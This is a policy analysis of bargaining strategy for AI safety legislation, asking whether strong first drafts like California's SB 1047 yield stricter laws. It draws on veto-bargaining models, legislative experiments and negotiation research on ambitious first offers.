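# Opening positions in AI safety legislation: do strong first drafts produce stronger laws?

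## What counts as an opening position in an AI safety bill?

AI safety legislation covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It addresses severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure with little human direction. The European Union enacted rules of this kind in its AI Act in 2024. California and New York followed with narrower laws in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026. Other bills have failed. The best known is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

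*Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, found that state AI bills tend to lose their most controversial clauses as they move through a legislature. A sponsor who expects this has to decide how much to ask for in the first draft, and people who want strong AI laws disagree about how much that should be.

Some people argue that advocates should ask for a lot, because if amendments remove something from every bill, a bill that starts with more should have more left at the end. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that if even SB 1047 met so much opposition, advocates gain little by holding back and should try to widen the range of policies that politicians take seriously (the "Overton window").

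Others say that a strong draft provokes opponents into defeating the bill, leaving the sponsor with nothing. In *tlevin's shortform*, tlevin argued that radical proposals can make their authors and allies look unreasonable, and that the more effective people in Washington collect small wins, each of which makes the next request smaller. tlevin concedes knowing of little systematic evidence either way. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, thinks the damage outlasts the bill, since a quick search shows which side someone took on SB 1047.

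*Extreme Leaders As Negotiation Anchors* (King, Schneer and Zeckhauser, 2022) examines votes in the US Congress since 1900. When a party chose an extreme leader, the laws that passed were closer to what the party's median member wanted, but fewer laws passed. The study covers leaders rather than drafts, so it settles nothing about AI bills. It suggests, though, that a strong first draft could have both effects, and that the useful question is how large each one is.

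### The bargaining terms, starting with a house

A bill's opening position is its first public text. It is like the list price of a house, which an owner might set at $600,000 when the house would sell for about $500,000. Opponents can have an opening position too, such as a demand that the state pass no law at all.

A high list price works as an anchor if it pulls bids upward. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 starts to notice features that might justify the price, such as the big backyard and the oak floors, and a bid near that figure begins to seem sensible. The buyer replies with a counteroffer, which can pull the price back down.

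If a homeowner and a buyer never agree, the owner keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money, an outcome called the reversion point. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) used the same idea to study votes on public spending, where the fall-back might be last year's budget or no budget at all. The law generally fixes the fall-back, and the proposer cannot change it. For an AI bill, the reversion point is whatever law applies if the bill fails, which in the United States has often meant no specific rules for frontier developers.

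Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo, such as a second owner who must also sign the sale of a house. Talks that end without a deal have reached an impasse, which for a bill means defeat, veto or expiry. A tradeable provision is a term that one side wants but will give up for something else, as when an owner who wanted to stay in the house until August agrees to leave earlier for a better price.

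House sales give a rough idea of the trade-off in starting high. *A Homeowner's Dilemma* (Bucchianeri and Minson, 2013) analyzed more than 14,000 transactions and found that overpricing the average home by 10 to 20% was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *How This Psychological Effect Skews Home Prices* reports a study of Danish sales from 1992 to 2016, in which a list price 20% above market value cut the chance of a swift sale by 20 to 30%. On those figures, a seller who overprices gains very little and runs a real risk of a slower sale. But a slow sale is less serious than a failed bill, and a seller has many possible buyers, while a bill's sponsors have only one governor to sign it.

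An invented case in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany, shows the same parts in a legislature. The limit on contributions to candidates for governor is $18,000, and the legislature passes a bill to lower it to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but expects a veto to look bad, so she offers to sign if the legislature will later raise the limit to $12,000, and it agrees. The reversion point was $18,000, and the legislature got $6,000 of the $16,000 cut it had asked for.

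The example can't show whether the limit would have ended lower if the legislature had asked for $8,000. Real bills have the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a draft that the sponsor chose not to introduce. AI bills are also harder to compare, because they contain dozens of clauses instead of a single number, so one bill can carry heavier fines than another and still cover fewer companies.

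### Where the bargaining happens

The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes California's procedure, which is a fair guide to the general pattern. A legislator takes an idea to the state's drafting office and introduces the resulting bill in one of the two chambers. The chamber must ordinarily wait 30 days before acting, which gives supporters and opponents time to read the text and organize. A policy committee hears the bill first, then a fiscal committee if the bill would cost money. Either committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, set it aside or vote it down.

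A bill that survives goes to the floor, where most bills need 21 of 40 votes in the Senate or 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The other chamber then repeats the procedure. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree or send the bill to a joint committee of three members from each chamber. Finally, the governor signs the bill, lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls overrides extremely rare.

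At each of these stages, someone can demand concessions. A committee can make its approval depend on amendments, floor members can hold back their votes, and a governor can signal which clauses would bring a veto.

Committee amendments can strengthen some parts of a bill while weakening others. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, shows both kinds of change. The version before the committee offered developers an exemption if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which left every covered developer with the full set of duties. It also made an optional audit scheme mandatory. However, it narrowed the shutdown clause to exclude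 copies outside the developer's control.

The opening position is the text that the sponsor first made public, even if a later version required more. Anyone who instead used the June text of SB 1047 as the opening and compared it with the last version would credit the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, with a mandatory audit that a committee had added.

In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill changing it, an arrangement called a chapter amendment. According to Reinvent Albany, the governor, the leaders of both chambers and usually the bill's sponsors negotiate the changes in private, and their agreement is informal. The original bill is the law until the second one takes effect, usually within a few months. The changes can be technical, or they can gut the bill. A sponsor may therefore face the hardest bargaining after both chambers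 have passed the bill.

### What the contested clauses would require

The least contested duty is to publish a safety framework, often with commercial secrets removed. In it, a developer must set out which severe risks its models might pose, how it will test for them and what it will do about them. CSIS found this duty in all nine sets of rules it compared, and notes that the major developers already follow many of the same practices. The duty therefore requires little extra of them, but they can no longer drop the practice whenever it becomes inconvenient.

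Incident reporting requires developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls. Few people object in principle, so the argument is about deadlines and what counts as an incident. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report after learning of an incident. Later state texts mostly allow 15 days, shortened to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

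In a third-party audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own published safety rules, whereas an independent evaluation tests how dangerous the model is, whatever those rules say. A company with weak rules could therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model. People in the debate often use the terms interchangeably, and CSIS discusses both under one heading. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to draft the EU's code of practice for these models, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry replied that the code's demand for outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Some of the resistance is probably about timing. Under the June text of SB 1047, a developer could not release a model from 2028 onward without an accredited auditor's certificate, so an outsider could have delayed a launch.

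A shutdown duty requires the developer to be able to switch a model off. SB 1047 would have required this ability before training began, and it covered the training run, the finished model and every copy that the developer controlled. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply mostly through engineering and procedure, but one that lets anyone download its model cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. For this reason, the Chamber of Commerce attacked the earlier wording as a threat to open-source AI, and the committee narrowed it. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the duty.

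Developer liability makes the company pay when its model causes harm. It doesn't specify what the company must do beforehand, and the amount owed depends on events nobody can foresee, which may explain why companies fear it more than paperwork. The June text of SB 1047 made defendants "jointly and severally" liable, so a claimant could collect the full sum from any one of them. The Chamber of Commerce wanted responsibility to rest with the user who intended the harm. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay by a critic of the bill published the day after the veto, said liability was really the only major provision to get significant public debate. Supporters replied that the bill only clarified liability that already existed.

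Pre-harm enforcement lets the state act before anyone is hurt. Without it, a company can ignore a safety rule for years and face no penalty until there is a disaster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a power for California's Attorney General to ask a court to halt or delete a model after harm or when public safety faced an imminent threat. The Attorney General could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

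Companies weigh these clauses differently because their businesses differ. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little under a law that requires one, and may be glad to see its rivals bound as well. A company that gives its models away worries most about liability and shutdown clauses. Start-ups care a lot about the size threshold. SB 1047 applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power to train, yet the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still argued that it would entrench the largest firms. A sponsor who drops a clause may therefore satisfy one opponent without changing the others' positions.

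### What a better final law could mean

People who argue about strong drafts often have different results in mind. Some mean stricter text, with more duties, more companies covered and heavier penalties. Others mean a better chance that a law passes at all. Still others mean a law that lasts, since a later amendment or a federal law can undo a state law. For example, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years.

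The last is actual safety, which need not follow from any of the others. CSIS calls the measures that everyone accepts a minimum common denominator, and doubts that legal mandates alone would be enough. It cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Nobody yet knows whether a stricter statute would have raised that number.

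Of these, public documents can show only strictness and passage, so the comparisons in later sections rest mainly on those two. There is also a trade-off between them, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. If laws are scored by how far they go beyond the reversion point, a strong draft might end as a law that scores 10 and have a 40% chance of passing, while a modest draft might end as a law that scores 6 and have an 80% chance. The expected scores are 4 and 4.8, so the modest draft is the better choice unless the strong draft's chance of passing rises above 48%. This calculation gives a failed bill a score of zero, but in practice a failed bill might make the next attempt easier or harder.

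### Sincere drafts and padded drafts

A strong bill can be a sincere draft, in which the sponsor wants every clause to become law, or a padded one. The sponsor of a padded draft includes some clauses intending to cut them, so that opponents can claim a victory and the part that matters to the sponsor passes.

Padding works only while the other side fails to recognize it. King and colleagues attribute the influence of extreme leaders to the opposition's understanding that such leaders will not compromise on moderate legislation. Everyone expects a padded clause to be dropped, so it lacks that influence, and while it remains in the bill it gives opponents one more thing to campaign against.

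An alternative to padding a bill is to offer opponents something they want. *Strategic compromise*, a study of education bills in California, Illinois and Texas, models a government that responds to a hostile interest group by asking for less of what the group opposes and adding more of what it wants. In the data, stronger opposition went with fewer reforms of the kind the group opposed, and bundling those reforms with ones it wanted counteracted the effect. SB 1047 included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which might have served this purpose, though whether anyone intended it to is a guess.

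Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of draft apart. A sponsor who drops a clause at the first objection may never have wanted it, or may have wanted it badly and given it up to save the rest. This report therefore uses "tradeable provision" to mean any clause that a sponsor can exchange for support, whatever the sponsor intended. Public statements are of limited help. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 called the bill's risk assessments and its ban on releasing the most dangerous models the bare minimum that Californians should expect, but a sponsor who had padded the bill would say the same as a sincere one.

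## What do models of legislative bargaining predict?

In the standard models of legislative bargaining, a sponsor gains nothing by first asking for more than the other side will accept. These models assume that everyone has fixed preferences, so a high opening demand has no anchoring effect. The outcome depends on who makes the final offer and what law applies if someone refuses it. A strong first draft can help or hurt the sponsor once the models include uncertainty, trades between clauses, and opponents who must decide whether a bill is worth fighting.

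### One offer, yes or no

In Romer and Rosenthal's model of spending votes, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only approve it or accept the fall-back, even if they would prefer some other budget. An official who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore propose the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fall-back.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies the same reasoning to a legislature and a president. It applies equally well to an AI bill and a governor. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, having no law counts as 0, and the governor's ideal law is 30. She dislikes a law more the further it is from 30 in either direction. No law and a law of 60 are both 30 points from her ideal, so she will sign anything up to 60. A sponsor who wants 90 should send her 60, because she would veto a law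 of 80, which is 50 points from her ideal.

In general, if the reversion point is *q* and the veto player's ideal is a higher number *p*, the veto player accepts anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. Persuading the veto player to raise *p* by one point therefore raises the upper limit by two. For example, if the reversion point is 0 and the sponsor convinces the governor that 35 would be better than 30, her limit rises from 60 to 70.

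The sponsor gets a law twice as strict as the governor wanted by offering 60, and asking for 90 first would not make the law any stricter. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that the legislature makes the same offer whether it has one chance or many, because the governor faces the same choice each time.

The result is different if members can amend the bill freely before the final vote. Suppose the pivotal member's ideal is 30, and half of the other members want a stricter law than that and half want a weaker one. The sponsor introduces a draft at 90, and someone moves to replace it with 30. The pivotal member and everyone who wants less than 30 vote for the change, and together they are a majority. No later amendment can beat 30, because the pivotal member would vote against a move in either direction, along with everyone who wants to move the other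 way. The bill ends up at 30 whether the first draft started at 90 or 40.

Real legislatures fall between these two cases. Committees and floor members can rewrite a bill, but California's governor can only accept or reject the finished text. In New York, chapter amendments let the governor propose her own terms, which reduces the legislature's advantage from making the last offer.

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately kept their model simple. It assumes a single vote, no vote trading, and a proposer who knows exactly what every voter wants, which sponsors of AI bills rarely know.

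### How existing law changes the bargain

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer gains when the fall-back, which takes effect if voters reject the proposal, is bad. They imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even if a cheaper bridge would serve them better. They also suggested a test in Oregon, where school districts could raise a limited sum without a vote. The limit was based on each district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. The model predicts that districts that spent more in 1916 would spend less today, other things being equal, because their voters could reject a budget without leaving the schools with almost nothing.

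For the governor whose ideal is 30, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Existing law | What the governor accepts | Best result for a sponsor who wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 to 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 only | 30 |

This is a problem for tlevin's strategy of collecting small wins, because in this model each win lowers the maximum strictness the governor will accept. A governor who would have signed a law at 60 when there was no law won't sign one above 40 once there is a law at 20. The strategy can still work if the first law changes people's views, perhaps because companies find compliance cheap. The model holds everyone's views fixed, so it can't show how likely that is.

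Existing law can also protect advocates. Suppose their ideal is 90, they can block a bill, and the law already stands at 50. A proposer must then offer at least 50 to win their consent, so a bill at 20 would fail. Stricter state AI laws could help advocates in Congress in the same way, if they have enough votes to block a federal bill.

### Uncertainty about what the governor will sign

If everyone knew the governor's limit, there would be no vetoes, because no sponsor would send a bill that was certain to fail. Cameron and McCarty point out that a rarely used veto can still be powerful, since legislatures write their bills to avoid it. To explain why vetoes happen, Cameron and McCarty drop the assumption that the legislature knows the limit.

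In one of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a sponsor wants 100 but doesn't know whether the governor is reluctant or willing. A reluctant governor has an ideal of 25 and signs anything up to 50. A willing governor has an ideal of 60 and would sign even 100. Either would sign a bill at 50, but a reluctant governor would veto a bill at 100 and leave the sponsor with nothing. If the sponsor has only one chance, he should ask for 100 when the probability that the governor is reluctant is below one half. A veto therefore doesn't prove that the sponsor made a mistake, because asking for 100 may have been the better choice given what he knew.

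Now suppose the sponsor might return with a bill at 50 after a veto. A willing governor then has a reason to bluff. If she signs 100, she gets a law 40 points from her ideal, but if she vetoes it and the sponsor returns with 50, she gets one only 10 points away. If the sponsor doesn't return, she is left with no law, which is 60 points away. In this example, she signs the strong bill only if the risk of no second bill is at least 60%.

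At exactly that risk, it makes sense for the sponsor to open at 100 even if the probability that the governor is reluctant is as high as 62.5%, because a veto no longer always leaves the sponsor with zero. So opening high and then retreating can be a good plan, but it depends on the governor believing that her veto would probably kill the issue. If she expects the sponsor to return next year with a milder bill, she can veto the strong one and wait.

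Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* counts 434 vetoes by US presidents between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate for very important bills was as high as 20% when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. A veto usually killed a minor bill, but Congress revised some of the most important bills and passed them again. Cameron's *Testing the Models* (2000) uses roll-call votes to estimate how far the text moved between versions. The estimates confirmed that concessions were an important part of the bargaining.

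This is good evidence that a veto can extract concessions, but weak evidence that opening with a strong bill helps. A concession shows that the second bill was milder than the first, not what a milder first bill would have achieved. The figures also come from presidential vetoes and may not apply to governors.

Governors can also bargain by threatening a veto. In a model by the economist Steven Matthews that Cameron and McCarty describe, the legislature concedes more after a threat, even though some threats are bluffs. A governor who would sign the full bill may say so, but all other governors have a reason to sound tougher than they are. Cameron reports that presidents facing a hostile Congress make such threats constantly and that the threats seem to work. A sponsor may therefore weaken a strong bill before it reaches the governor, with no veto on record to explain the change.

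Congress sometimes sends the president a popular bill that he is sure to veto because it wants voters to see him reject it. Cameron's standard example is the family leave bill that George H. W. Bush vetoed. Counting such a bill as a failed attempt to get a strong law would be a mistake, since its supporters may have preferred a campaign issue to a compromise.

### The advantage of writing the proposal

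Debate starts from the sponsor's text, which gives the sponsor a clear advantage over other legislators. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) built the standard model of this advantage in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. In it, legislators divide a fixed sum, and the result depends on who may make proposals and how the others may respond.

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model with groups of five people dividing $25 by majority vote. A die roll decided who proposed a division. If the group rejected it, the sum shrank by a fifth to $20 and the die was rolled again. A player who votes no can therefore expect $4 on average from the next round, one fifth of $20. In theory, the proposer offers two people $4 each, gives the other two nothing and keeps $17.

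That prediction assumes an immediate vote. In other sessions, a second person chosen at random could either call the vote or propose an amendment. The two people left with nothing would propose an amendment if chosen, so the model predicts only a 50% chance that the first proposal survives the first round. The proposer also has to pay each partner $6 instead of $4, and keeps $13.

Real players gained from proposing, but much less than the theory predicts, and amendments removed much of that gain. In the divisions that groups accepted, proposers kept an average of $8.30 without amendments and $6.21 with them, compared with an equal share of $5. In the first round, players voted against every share below $4.

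High demands also carried a risk of retaliation, which the theory omits. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analyzed all the majority-rule experiments of this type through 2018. Proposers asked for more than other players got, but when a proposal failed, players retaliated against its author and its supporters. Baranski and Morton suggest that fear of retaliation may discourage high demands. This resembles Leicht's worry that a side taken on SB 1047 follows people into later debates.

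Allowing amendments can delay agreement for longer than Baron and Ferejohn's model predicted, according to *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026). The proposer doesn't know who will get the next chance to amend. Satisfying everyone would mean giving up too much, so the proposer satisfies some members and risks an amendment from the rest. The proposer also has to share the advantage of proposing with whoever endorses the text. The delay can even leave every member worse off than under a ban on amendments.

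These games are about dividing money, so they apply only partly to AI bills. A proposer can give one member $4 and another nothing, but a safety rule is equally strict for everyone who votes on it. The effect sizes therefore don't carry over, but a sponsor should probably still expect some benefit from writing the first text, and less of it when many people can amend. A long bill may preserve more of the benefit than a short one, because a committee with only one afternoon may rewrite the liability clause and leave the reporting clause unchanged.

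### Clauses to trade

When a bill only sets a single number, the sponsor can only raise or lower that number. A bill with several clauses allows trades, because people can disagree about which clauses matter most.

Suppose a governor wants credit for an AI law and will accept up to 6 points of political damage to get it (the numbers are invented). A third-party audit would do her 4 points of damage and is worth 8 points to the sponsor. Developer liability would do her 8 points of damage and is worth 6 to the sponsor. She would veto a bill with both clauses, which would do 12 points of damage, but sign one with only the audit, so the sponsor should give up liability and keep the audit.

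However, the sponsor could have reached the same law by leaving liability out of the first draft. Including it helps him only if removing it later makes others more willing to accept the rest of the bill. For example, AI companies might oppose an audit requirement on its own but stay neutral on it once the sponsor removes liability. A committee chair who wants to show that the committee's amendments mattered might support the bill after winning one. If the companies would have tolerated an audit-only bill from the start, the liability clause gained him nothing and gave them a reason to organize against him.

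### When a strong draft brings in more opponents

The models so far assume a fixed set of participants. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) argued that the result of a conflict depends heavily on who joins it. When a third person joins a fight between two others, the fight changes no matter what that person does. People who are losing a private dispute have a reason to take it to the public, and slow procedures help them because each delay gives them another chance to agitate. A bill that must pass several committees and two chambers gives them many such chances.

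Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and said that such a view can't be proved. On this view, a strong draft may attract companies that would have ignored a mild one, but it may also attract supporters.

A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows the danger to the sponsor. If a bill of strictness *x* passes, the sponsor gains *x* and opponents lose *x*. The bill has an 80% chance of passing if nobody campaigns against it. A campaign costs the opponents 25 and cuts the chance to 30%.

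The campaign lowers the chance of passage by 50 percentage points, from 80% to 30%, so it reduces the opponents' expected loss by 0.5*x*, which exceeds 25 only when *x* is above 50. A draft at 50 therefore meets no campaign, and the sponsor's expected gain is 0.8 × 50 = 40. A draft at 80 meets one, and the expected gain falls to 0.3 × 80 = 24. Even a draft at 100 has an expected gain of only 30.

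Different assumptions can reverse the advice:

| Situation | Cost of campaign | Chance of passing despite it | Opponents campaign when *x* exceeds | Expected gain at 50 | Expected gain at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25 | 30% | 50 | 40 | 24 |
| Cheaper, less effective campaign | 10 | 60% | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Opponents already organized | 5 | 30% | 10 | 15 | 24 |

In the second row, the strong draft provokes a campaign but is still the better choice, because the campaign does less damage. In the third row, opponents already have lobbyists and a coalition, so another campaign costs them little and they fight both drafts. A sponsor who chooses the weaker draft there gives up strictness without avoiding a campaign. It therefore matters a great deal whether the opposition would have formed anyway.

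Lowering a demand later doesn't always undo the effect of having made it. A sponsor might plan to open at 80 and amend the bill to 50 before the vote. If the opponents wait to see the amendment, the sponsor loses nothing by opening high. But if they have already spent their 25, they can't get it back, and they still gain by fighting a bill at 50. The sponsor then has a 30% chance of a law worth 50, so his expected gain is 15, compared with 40 if the first draft had been at 50.

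### How much risk a stronger law is worth

Suppose a failed bill is worth nothing and a strong draft makes the final law 25% more valuable. The strong draft then has a higher expected value only if it reduces the chance of passage by less than a fifth of the original chance, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If that chance was 80%, it must stay above 64%.

By the same rule, a sponsor can give up as much as half of the original chance of passage for a law worth twice as much. In the first version of the campaign example, the draft at 80 was worth 60% more than the draft at 50, so the sponsor could have let the chance of passage fall from 80% to 50%, but the campaign lowered it to 30%.

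This calculation uses the value of the law that finally passes. If a committee cuts a strong draft back to the text that a modest draft would have produced, the strong draft adds no value, and the sponsor shouldn't accept any extra risk for it.

If the sponsor can try again next session, a strong draft can be worth proposing at a lower chance of passing, because failure still has some value. Suppose a modest law is worth 40 and a strong one 50, and the modest draft has an 80% chance of passing. If either draft fails, the sponsor has even odds of getting a law worth 40 next session, so failure is worth 20, ignoring any harm from the year's delay. The modest draft then has an expected value of 36, or 0.8 × 40 plus 0.2 × 20. The strong draft needs a 53% chance of passing to match it, compared with 64% if there were no second attempt.

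But the failure of a strong draft may affect the next attempt. If it makes enemies and cuts the value of trying again from 20 to 10, the strong draft needs a 65% chance of passing, slightly more than when there was no second attempt. If it wins allies and raises that value to 30, a 30% chance is enough. With these numbers, a sponsor deciding how much to ask for needs to know how a defeat would affect the next bill almost as much as how likely the defeat is.

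## Do ambitious first offers work in negotiation experiments?

In most experiments, people who open with an ambitious offer get better terms when they reach a deal, but they reach fewer deals. The bargaining models above assume that an opening offer doesn't change what the other side is willing to accept. Researchers can test this assumption by giving similar negotiators different opening offers and comparing the results.

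### Better deals, but fewer of them

The most complete review is the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, which combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports results as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If prices in a used-car exercise had a standard deviation of $500, a *g* of 1.14 would mean that sellers who opened ambitiously got about $570 more on average than sellers who opened moderately. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

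| Comparison | Outcome | Number of effects | *g* | *g* after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first or second | Value of the deal to the first mover | 80 | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Higher or lower first offers, as negotiators chose them | Value of the deal to the first mover | 53 | 1.56 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offers, as researchers assigned them | Value of the deal to the first mover | 187 | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
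| Ambitious or moderate first offers | Chance of a deal | 13 | −0.42 | No bias found |
| Ambitious or moderate first offers | Recipient's satisfaction | 41 | −0.40 | −0.34 by one method |

A bill's sponsor nearly always moves first, so the 1.14 matters more here than the 0.42. But it is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Petrowsky and colleagues checked for this bias in seven ways. Three methods found none in the 1.14, but four did, and the two that could correct for it gave 0.56 and 0.32. The 0.56 was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. None of the seven methods found bias in the estimate for failed deals, so publication bias may have inflated the benefit of an ambitious offer but not the risk of a failed deal.

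The benefit also increases with how ambitious the offer is. Each extra percentage point between the two opening offers added about 0.045 to *g*, so an opening 10% higher than the alternative has a predicted effect of about 0.45.

The evidence on failed deals is much thinner, with 13 effects from seven studies, all about a single issue such as price. Five of the effects come from Yan and Pena-Marin, who compared very similar offers, such as $325,499 and $324,599, and found almost no difference in the chance of a deal. Experiments that doubled the opening price found effects between −0.50 and −1.09. The average of −0.42 may therefore understate the risk that a very large demand will prevent a deal.

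By a standard statistical conversion, −0.42 means roughly that if a moderate offer had an 80% chance of leading to a deal, an ambitious one would have about a 65% chance. If failure is worth nothing, the ambitious offer would then have to make the deal about 23% more valuable to be worth the risk. The estimate is imprecise, and the ambitious offer's chance could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 77%.

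### The failed negotiations that studies leave out

Many studies of first offers analyze only the negotiations that ended in a deal. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* cites the negotiation scholar Max Bazerman, who points out that this skews the results and that people in experiments may be more eager to reach agreement than real negotiators are.

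Suppose 100 sellers open high and 100 open moderately (the numbers are invented). The high openers close 50 deals with an average profit of $60, and the moderate openers close 80 deals with an average profit of $50. In a study of only completed deals, opening high would appear to earn $10 more per deal. But if each failed negotiation counts as zero, the high openers earned an average of $30 each and the moderate openers earned $40.

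In *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), Schweinsberg and colleagues found in two experiments that extreme first offers offend people and make them walk away. One experiment compared opening prices of £280 and £140. According to figures listed by Petrowsky and colleagues, the higher opening had a very large advantage (*g* = 5.38) in the sample of 35 that reached agreement. In a sample of 69 that included the failed negotiations, opening high was a disadvantage (*g* = −0.50).

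Schweinsberg and colleagues also compared recipients with more and less bargaining power, and found that extreme offers left both groups less satisfied. The drop was somewhat larger among powerful recipients, with effects of −0.76 and −0.80, compared with −0.54 and −0.47 among weaker ones. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but powerful recipients evidently take offense too.

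Anyone who studies only enacted AI laws makes the same mistake, because their sample includes strong drafts that became fairly strong laws but leaves out strong drafts that never passed.

### Why a first offer changes the reply

Numbers can influence people's estimates even when they carry no information. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

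One explanation is that people start from the number they have heard and adjust until they reach something plausible, stopping too close to where they started. Another is selective accessibility, the process that led the earlier townhouse buyer to notice the oak floors. In one experiment, researchers asked whether Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 meters. The question affected estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width, which supports the idea that the meaning of a number matters.

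An opening offer can also be a signal. A buyer who receives a confident demand may infer that the seller has other buyers and doesn't need this deal.

In an earlier meta-analysis, Orr and Guthrie found only partial support for the idea that experts resist anchoring. Neither experience nor better information about the item reliably protected negotiators from it.

Petrowsky and colleagues ran two experiments to compare eight possible explanations, and preregistered both by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In one, 1,052 people played buyers who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated to buy a café, with several issues to settle and room to trade one off against another.

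After seeing the opening offer, buyers estimated the chance that the talks would fail and rated the prospects for the relationship. They then made up to four counteroffers to a scripted seller who never reduced the original demand. In both experiments, higher openings led to higher counteroffers, but they also led buyers to expect a greater chance of failure and a worse relationship. The experiments didn't test free bargaining, in which a seller who asked for $36 million could lower the price. Three of the four prices for the plant were also above the buyer's limit, so the buyers' pessimism isn't surprising.

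Adding issues clearly weakened the benefit of an ambitious offer. Each step up in the seller's opening raised buyers' final counteroffers by 0.50 standard deviations in the plant sale and by 0.38, about a quarter less, in the café sale, which had several issues. Each step also lowered the expected chance of a deal, by 0.40 standard deviations in the plant sale and 0.34 in the café sale, but that difference may be due to chance.

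Anger was the best predictor of expecting the negotiation to fail. It accounted for 42% of the explained variation in the expected chance of a deal for the plant and 52% for the café. Finding the seller unpleasant accounted for another 25% and 32%, respectively.

The reasons for higher counteroffers are less clear. The paper's summary attributes them to selective accessibility, and buyers who thought more about the plant's advantages did offer more. But contrary to the theory, higher openings made buyers think about those advantages less, perhaps because the price annoyed them. The seller's apparent power is a better explanation, at least for the plant, where it accounted for 44% of the explained variation in final counteroffers, compared with 12% for the café. The researchers asked about all these reactions after the bargaining, so buyers' answers may partly be explanations they made up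 afterward.

If anger causes most of the failures, how a sponsor presents a strong bill may matter as well as its contents. But these experiments varied only the size of the demand, so they can't show whether a polite explanation would have prevented the anger.

### What 26 million eBay negotiations show

In *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023), Schweinsberg and colleagues studied more than 26 million eBay negotiations in which people spent their own money. Sellers list an item at a price, and buyers can propose a lower one. The seller can then accept, refuse or counter, and the exchange can last up to three rounds.

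Lower offers led to lower prices in a nearly straight line. In *Optimizing Counteroffers*, a later analysis of the same data, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) found that when the item sold, an offer $10 lower on a $100 item went with a final price about $8 lower. But only 11.8 million of the 26.5 million negotiations, about 45%, ended in a sale.

The risk of failure followed a more complicated curve, which the business school ESMT Berlin (2023) divides into three ranges. Between 100% and 90% of the list price, a lower offer carried no extra risk. The risk rose steadily as offers fell to about 20% of the list price, then leveled off, presumably because sellers already regarded such offers as hopeless. Offers at simple fractions of the list price succeeded more often than nearby offers. On a $100 item, for example, an offer of $50 was more likely to lead to a deal than one of $51.

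Schweinsberg and colleagues balanced price against risk and put the ideal offer at 80% of the list price. The figure ranged from 33% to 95%, depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer wanted it. There is no reason to think 80% would suit a bill. The more useful finding for a sponsor is that a little ambition added almost no risk, but the risk grew quickly as offers became more ambitious.

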